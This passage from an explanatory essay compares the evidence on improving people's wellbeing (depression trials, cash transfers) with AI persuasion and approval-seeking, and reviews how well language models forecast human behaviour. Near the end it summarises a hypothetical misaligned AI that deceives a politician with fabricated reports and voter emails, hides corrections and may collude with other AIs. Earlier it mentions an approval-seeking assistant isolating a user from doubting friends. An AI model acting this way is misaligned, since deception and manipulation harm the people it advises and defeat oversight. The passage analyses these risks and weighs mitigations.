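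Chibanda and colleagues enrolled 573 people with high scores on a 14-point symptom questionnaire. Half the clinics offered the bench, while the others offered usual care with extra information and support, including medication if needed. Six months later, the bench group averaged 3.8 points and the comparison group 8.9. Symptoms of depression were present in 14% of the bench group and 50% of the comparison group.

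These are very large effects, but Chibanda and colleagues didn't follow people beyond six months. They also couldn't tell which part of the programme had worked. Participants could also join a group where they talked about their experiences while crocheting bags to sell, so company or income may have contributed as well as the counselling. The interviewers weren't supposed to know which clinics had offered the programme, but some could have guessed from seeing the bench.

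A later trial found much less benefit. *Effect of the Friendship Bench Intervention on Antiretroviral Therapy Outcomes* (2023) tested the programme among people taking HIV medicine in Bikita, a rural part of Zimbabwe. Negative numbers in the table mean that the bench group had fewer symptoms or that its symptoms had fallen further.

| | Harare | Bikita |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 573 clinic patients, 42% with HIV | 516 people with HIV |
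| Typical age | 33 | 46 |
| Symptoms at 3 months | Not measured | −1.65 points |
| Symptoms at 6 months | −4.86 points | −1.57 points |
| Symptoms at 9 months | Not measured | −1.63 points |
| Symptoms at 12 months | Not measured | No detectable difference |
| Separate depression questionnaire | Large improvement at 6 months | No detectable difference at any point |

At six months, the benefit in Bikita was about a third of the benefit in Harare. The participants in Bikita were older and all had HIV, their sessions were a week apart instead of about three days, and follow-up ran into the COVID-19 pandemic. Any of these could explain the smaller benefit. Without knowing why the programme worked so well in Harare, we can't tell which change weakened it or what to alter before trying it elsewhere.

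A programme's delivery can change as well as its setting. In Harare, participants attended a median of five sessions. By the time McGuire, Dupret and colleagues (2024) assessed the programme for the Happier Lives Institute in *The wellbeing cost-effectiveness of StrongMinds and Friendship Bench*, clients were attending an average of 1.12. They still recommend the programme, partly because the first session takes the client through the whole process of solving a problem, but they call the low attendance their biggest uncertainty.

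A programme in Uganda ran into similar trouble. StrongMinds, a charity that offers group interpersonal therapy, normally has adults treat adults. In a trial that Baird, Özler and colleagues report in *Therapy, Mental Health, and Human Capital Accumulation among Adolescents in Uganda*, its partner BRAC had young, inexperienced leaders treat teenage girls, and 44% of the participants never came to a session. McGuire and colleagues describe the effects as very small and argue that the trial is weak evidence about StrongMinds' usual programme. They may be right, but the method used with adults still didn't transfer easily to adolescents.

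Moving a treatment to a new place doesn't always weaken it. Tong, Miguel and colleagues note in *Psychotherapy for adult depression in low- and middle-income countries* that earlier meta-analyses found larger effects of therapy in non-Western trials than in Western ones. A helper who knows only the steps of a treatment, and not why it works, can't predict whether it will work better or worse in a new place.

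### Giving people money

Cash transfers require even less knowledge of psychology than a script does. A charity gives poor households money and lets them decide how to spend it. In 2022, Joel McGuire, Caspar Kaiser and Anders Bach-Mortensen combined 45 studies of cash transfers in low- and middle-income countries, covering about 117,000 people. After an average of two years, recipients' wellbeing and mental health were about 0.10 standard deviations better than those of people who hadn't received the money. The effect is small, but it was still present after a much longer follow-up than in most of the chatbot or persuasion trials.

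The charity doesn't need a model of each household because the recipients know whether they need a roof, school fees or food. They may overestimate how happy a new roof will make them, as people generally do, but they only have to be right that a dry house is better than a wet one. Wilson and Gilbert found that people are good at such judgements.

Psychological knowledge seems to make improving wellbeing cheaper. McGuire and colleagues compare programmes by how many wellbeing-adjusted life years they produce. One such year is a one-point rise on a 0–10 wellbeing scale for one person for one year. For every $1,000 donated, they estimate that the Friendship Bench produces 49 of these years, StrongMinds 40, and GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash, 7.55.

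The comparison depends on several judgements, and McGuire and colleagues rate the quality of the evidence for both therapy programmes as only low to moderate. If they relied entirely on the Uganda trial, their estimate for StrongMinds would fall to 6.95, slightly below their estimate for cash. So knowing how to treat depression may let a donation do five or six times as much good as cash, but it may add nothing if a charity applies the treatment badly.

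### What a recipe saves and what it costs

These successes count against the strong form of the asymmetry, that nobody can improve a life without a deep causal understanding of it. Cade was wrong about mania and the counsellors in Harare had nine days of training, but both relieved a great deal of suffering. If researchers have already tested a method, the person using it can do without a theory of why it works.

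The effort comes earlier, when someone has to find and test the method. The Friendship Bench team developed its programme over 20 years of community research, then ran a pilot and waited six months for the results of the main trial. Persuasion researchers can measure their results as soon as the conversations end, and they would have this advantage even if persuasion and wellbeing were equally complicated.

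A recipe that works in one case may work less well in another, and this applies to persuasion too. Facts worked well for changing political attitudes but were the least effective way to get petitions signed. A persuader who moves to a new task can find out within a day that a method works poorly and switch to another, while the people running the bench in Bikita needed months to learn that it was less effective there than in Harare.

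An assistant trying to help the user with the year-long low mood could therefore start without a theory of depression. It could ask about her problems, following the bench script, or encourage her to see a doctor about a treatment backed by good evidence. It would need to understand more if these steps failed, or if her situation was unlike that of anyone in the trials.

### Relieving harm and raising contentment

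Nearly all these successes relieved a harm that people already recognised. The Harare trial accepted only people who scored at least 9 on the symptom questionnaire, and the cash went to mostly poor people in low- and middle-income countries. By contrast, Folk and Dunn's review looked for studies of people who weren't in treatment and found little evidence of lasting gains.

Relief might take less knowledge for several reasons. When the harm is known, the helper knows what to change. People who are badly off also have more room to improve than someone who already rates her life 8 out of 10 and can gain at most two points. People in serious trouble may share a few common problems, such as pain or lack of money, while what a contented person lacks may be particular to her. If people adapt less to depression and chronic pain than to most good fortune, relief from those conditions should also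 last longer than the pleasure of a new car.

Some trials have compared people who started out worse off with those who started out better off. In Harare, people with more severe symptoms at the start improved more on measures of anxiety and disability, though not detectably more on the main questionnaire. In 2022 Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn reported an experiment that gave $10,000 to each of 200 people in seven countries. Recipients in the three poorer countries gained about three times as much happiness as those in the four richer ones. People in the richer countries still became happier on average, so it is possible without a psychological theory to help people who are already doing fairly well, though each unit of happiness costs much more.

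The gap in required knowledge may therefore be widest for people whose lives are already going well. A contented user will probably need very little prompting to say she is satisfied, so an assistant seeking her approval needs to learn almost nothing. An assistant trying to improve her life further has few tested methods to choose from. If the user is depressed, an assistant trying to help her can draw on decades of trials, while one seeking her approval may find it harder to get her to say she is satisfied.

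## Would a more capable AI close the gap?

When an assistant runs out of tested methods for helping people, a more capable AI should be better at finding new ones. If lack of knowledge is the only obstacle, the gap between changing minds and improving lives may close as AI systems learn more. But greater capability can't speed up everything that learning about wellbeing requires, and a system that has learned what would help someone may still pursue something else.

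### Ignorance as a problem to solve

In the paper that introduced the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom also argues that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek some of the same things as means to those goals. One is information, because it usually helps an agent make better decisions. In formal models, the value of a piece of information is the difference between what the agent can expect to achieve with it and without it.

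Suppose there is a 60% chance that the user with the year-long low mood is low because she sleeps badly, and a 40% chance that it is because she is lonely. The right remedy would raise her wellbeing by one point, and the wrong one would do nothing. An assistant that has to guess will treat her sleep, for an expected gain of 0.6 points. Knowing the cause would add 0.4 points to that gain. Now suppose the approval-seeking assistant has a joke that gets a "yes" nine times out of ten, whatever the cause. Knowing the cause would not improve those odds. If both assistants start out equally ignorant, only the one trying to improve her wellbeing has a reason to find out more.

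Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. In this example, information promotes the goal by raising the user's expected wellbeing, but only if the assistant can act on what it learns.

Information also has drawbacks, and Bostrom accepts that an agent may sometimes prefer to stay ignorant. If the assistant spent six months finding the cause before doing anything, the user would get the full benefit for only half the year, an average of 0.5 points. Guessing would be better. It would be better still to treat her sleep straight away and switch to loneliness if she hadn't improved after six months, which gives an average of 0.8. This assumes the assistant can tell by then whether the treatment worked.

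The assistant could also ask her. o3 rarely asked in MindGames, but *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* (Gausen, 2025) reports that other AI systems were better than humans at extracting secrets in deception games. The games involved 16,000 people, who had an incentive not to tell an AI anything. A user who wants help should be easier to question, although she may not know why she feels low.

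This kind of ignorance doesn't contradict the orthogonality thesis, but Armstrong says the thesis is false if we take it literally. He excludes from it goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals so complex that the agent can barely function. One of his examples is an agent that needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is. Waiting a year to see whether someone's life has improved is different, because the assistant knows what it is waiting for. An assistant that had to settle the philosophy of wellbeing before it could act would be closer to Armstrong's example.

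Yudkowsky thinks a "nice" AI is possible to the extent that someone offered a billion dollars to be nice could say how to do it, and that what they described would be physically achievable. Learning more helps mostly with the first condition. If a user is low because she can't pay her rent, an assistant that can only talk may understand her problem perfectly and still be unable to solve it.

### Predicting people's choices

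*Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024) tested how much an AI could learn about people from existing data. The team converted 160 psychology experiments into text, covering more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people, and trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, to predict each choice. Nature published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

Binz and colleagues tested the resulting model, Centaur, on people whose choices they had left out of the training. On average, it assigned a probability of about 64% to the option a person chose, compared with 57% for psychologists' specialised models and 56% for the original Llama. (These are geometric averages, converted from the scores in the paper.) It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, and also when the researchers replaced spaceships with magic carpets in a familiar task or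 added a third option to a task that had two.

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanisms, and that the same method could fit data that didn't come from humans. On this view, Centaur has an enormous amount of shallow psychological knowledge. But the test of deep causal understanding is prediction in new conditions, and Centaur's predictions were accurate in some of those. For this question, the missing mechanisms matter only if their absence makes its predictions fail.

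*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) gives evidence of such a failure. It accepts that a simulator could be useful without explaining anything, and that Centaur predicts a person's next choice well from their earlier ones. But when Centaur generated behaviour on its own, the results differed systematically from human data. Binz and colleagues had reported a good match in simulations of this kind, so the disagreement may depend on the tasks and measures. A failure here matters for wellbeing because an assistant simulating a user's next year has no record of that year to work from.

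Simulated people could still make research much faster. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), AI agents developed theories of human choice using 50 experiments on Centaur, each with 25 simulated participants. The run took roughly 24 hours on a single chip. The researchers then tested the theories on ten experiments with real people and found that theories from simulated data can carry over to humans. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) proposes simulating particular kinds of people by giving the model their age, nationality or psychiatric symptom scores.

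Participants in these experiments chose between pairs of options, which takes a real person only a few seconds. Simulation would save far more time in a study that follows people for a year. But Centaur learned mainly from laboratory tasks like these, so its success with them is weak evidence that it could simulate someone's recovery from depression.

### Forecasting experiments

Predicting what a person will choose is different from predicting what an intervention will change. *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4 on 70 American survey experiments with 469 effects. GPT-4 simulated how a representative sample of Americans would respond to each version of the materials, and the researchers compared the simulated answers across versions. An earlier version of the paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science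 Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual effects.

GPT-4 did about as well as the combined forecasts of a group of people, and the correlation between its predictions and the results stayed high for studies that weren't public when its training data ended. But Steve Bickley, of Queensland University of Technology, notes that the actual effects were typically about half as large as GPT-4 predicted. Such overestimates matter little to someone choosing the best of several messages, but they could mislead someone deciding whether any of them is worth the cost.

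Other studies have mixed results. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, with lower accuracy on subjects such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Because the experiments came from well-known economics papers, the models may have seen some of the results in training. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues) found that training on 2.9 million responses from earlier experiments improved predictions for completely new ones. But *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* concludes from existing evaluations that replacing participants with simulated ones sometimes works but is unreliable.

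The most convincing test is Vivalt's *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026). She gave models the plans for economics studies, almost all of them randomised trials, and had them forecast the effects without searching the internet. The studies' results came out after the models' training data ended. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers.

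| Method of forecasting | Median error (standard deviations) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.035 |
| No effect | Not reported | 0.040 |

The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the true result 80% of the time, and five of the six models gave ranges that contained it 75% to 83% of the time. Errors tended to be larger when the ranges were wider. She can't completely rule out that some results leaked into the training data, but the models still beat the simple benchmark when she removed the papers they had forecast most accurately. Studies with detailed plans may also be easier to forecast than most.

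### Forecasts help most when effects are large

A median error of 0.053 standard deviations is small for an economics trial, but it is about as large as the benefit that personal information brought to later wellbeing in the GPT-4o advice trial. A forecast with that error could easily miss a benefit of that size, though it would rarely mistake a film clip that strongly affects mood for one that has no effect.

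The earlier formula for choosing the best of 12 options shows how much this could matter. The expected gain was 1.63 × r × s, where s is how much the options' true effects vary and r is the correlation between predicted and true effects. If forecasts have random errors with standard deviation e, then

r = s / √(s² + e²)

Astra's e was about 0.12 after Vivalt removed the error due to random variation in the trials. If the options' effects have a standard deviation of 0.2, r is 0.86 and the expected gain is 0.28. If the standard deviation is a tenth of that, 0.02, r falls to 0.16 and the expected gain to 0.005, about a fiftieth of the gain in the first case.

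This probably exaggerates the difference. A forecaster may make smaller errors when the effects are small, and an error that affects every option equally wouldn't change their order. But the direction should be right, so the same forecasting skill helps more with some goals than with others. It would be very useful for choosing between a treatment that works and one that doesn't, but much less useful for choosing between two kind replies to someone who is already fairly content. Persuaders face the same limit when their options are nearly equal, as with the eight strategies for getting petitions signed.

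Forecasting may still help persuaders sooner. A typical survey experiment shows people some text and then asks for their opinion, which is close to what a persuader does. Ashokkumar and colleagues also considered how people could misuse such forecasts. Bickley describes a test of whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's willingness to get vaccinated. A model that refuses to write such posts might still rank them. Someone running a vaccination campaign could use the same ranking to decide which posts to answer first.

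### What still takes a year

A model can forecast in minutes how a user will feel next year, but nobody can check the forecast until then. Suppose a research programme spends two years designing and analysing trials and ten years waiting for their results. An AI that did the design and analysis instantly would shorten the programme from twelve years to ten. It could run more trials at once, but any trial that depends on earlier results would still have to wait for them.

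A capable AI could avoid some of the waiting by using long-running surveys that have already followed many people through illness, marriage and unemployment. It could analyse far more of this data than any researcher. But people who change jobs differ from people who stay in them, so the data may not show what a change of job would do for this user. An AI could also choose its trials better. Vivalt suggests focusing research on questions where forecasts are uncertain and the answer could change a decision.

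Some trials would be unethical, such as making a random half of a group unemployed to see how they cope. Research on manipulation is restricted too, because it would be hard to justify an experiment that left people with false beliefs or a harmful dependence. But a company can test which replies earn more hearts without anyone noticing, and the Facebook experiment became controversial only after its researchers published it. So companies may learn more about winning approval than scientists learn about either manipulating people's mental states or improving them.

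Data can't settle every dispute about wellbeing. Yudkowsky follows the philosopher David Hume in separating simple facts from claims about what is better. A user might want more than anything to finish a novel, although writing it makes her miserable. Even if an AI could perfectly forecast her life with the novel and without it, a hedonist would still prefer the life with less misery, while a desire theorist might prefer the one with the novel.

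A more capable AI might find better philosophical arguments about what counts as improvement, or it could avoid that dispute by treating conditions such as depression, where trials also give results within weeks. The delays and disputes would then mostly hinder efforts to help people whose lives are already going well.

### Knowing what helps without aiming at it

An AI might know how to improve someone's life but never do it because it has a different goal. Yudkowsky's thought experiment about aliens who pay people to make paperclips suggests a way to distinguish this from ignorance. Suppose the aliens offered the approval-seeking assistant whatever it wanted in return for improving the user's year. If the assistant then succeeded, it already had the knowledge but had been pursuing another goal. If it still failed, it lacked either the knowledge or the means.

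Developers can do something similar by giving the same model a different objective. Williams and colleagues' chatbot therapist would pass such a test, since it still gave appropriate advice to the simulated users who rewarded that advice.

More knowledge wouldn't change such a system's goal. Yudkowsky argues that an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips could predict extremely accurately what people would say about right and wrong without being motivated by any of it. He also notes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't say every design can have every goal. For example, AIXI-tl, a theoretical design, can only have goals about its own inputs, such as a reward signal. An assistant with that kind of design could aim at the user's "yes" but not at her wellbeing, however well it understood her. Bostrom accepts that his thesis doesn't make it easy in practice to give an AI a goal that respects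 human values.

Developers may prefer the easier goal. Gausen warns that training on short-term preferences may select features that seem beneficial at first but harm wellbeing in the long run. She cites the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues. The trial is a reason for concern, but it doesn't show that this has already happened, because it tested AI versions that the researchers had made rather than versions that a company's training had selected.

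If developers do train an assistant for approval, a better understanding of people could lead it to help the user or to harm her. The assistant might find that the surest way to keep her satisfied all year is to treat her depression, or to isolate her from friends who doubt its advice.

A company with millions of users could instead train its assistant for wellbeing, since it could afford follow-ups like those in the advice trial. To avoid waiting for the results, it could train the assistant on forecasts of wellbeing. But the forecasts would be a proxy with the same weaknesses as any other, so the company would still have to check them by asking users later how they were.

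### Is there a ceiling on persuasion?

Better psychological knowledge might also make persuasion much more powerful. The trials so far give little sign of this, since knowing more about the participants barely helped. But none of them tested a persuader that understood participants deeply, so they can't show how persuasive one could be.

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that the usual picture of persuasion, a salesman making a pitch, is wrong. The post describes a hypothetical misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend, trying to turn a busy politician against a loyal adviser. The politician once dismissed the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state then had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. When the AI says the adviser is disloyal, a think tank's report and many emails from voters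 seem to support the claim, but much of this material comes from the same AI. When the politician asks for the case against the claim, the AI supplies only weak arguments.

This can work even if the politician isn't gullible, because it is sensible to trust an adviser that is usually right. The AI needs to know very little psychology, but it needs to know a lot about infrastructure and everything else it advises on, because it can only earn trust by being useful. Its power comes from its record and its control over what the politician reads, so understanding the politician's mind better might add little.

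The post answers several objections. Governments might adopt AI slowly, but the post notes that they are already adopting it. People might resist beliefs that go against their interests, but the post argues that believing a very capable AI will usually be in their interests. Other people or AIs might expose the lie, but according to the post, the correction probably wouldn't reach the politician or change his mind. Its example is tobacco executives, who long maintained that smoking was safe. But they had a financial reason to say so, which makes them better evidence that people resist unwelcome beliefs than that people accept whatever a trusted source tells them.

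In the conspiracy experiments, corrections reversed false beliefs that an AI had induced, but participants saw those corrections, whereas the AI in the post would try to hide them. The post deliberately assumes that the AI is working hard to deceive, that other AIs may join in and that nobody has taken precautions. It suggests having AIs with conflicting goals check one another and preventing copies of the same AI from sharing a large memory. Its author isn't sure that these measures would be enough.

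Even in this scenario, the author doesn't expect an AI to convince people that 1 + 1 = 3. The limit may therefore depend on how easily people can check a claim for themselves. The politician can't easily check whether an adviser is loyal, but the user with the year-long low mood knows whether she slept last night and whether she dreads getting up. An assistant trying to convince her she was happy would have to explain away new evidence every morning.
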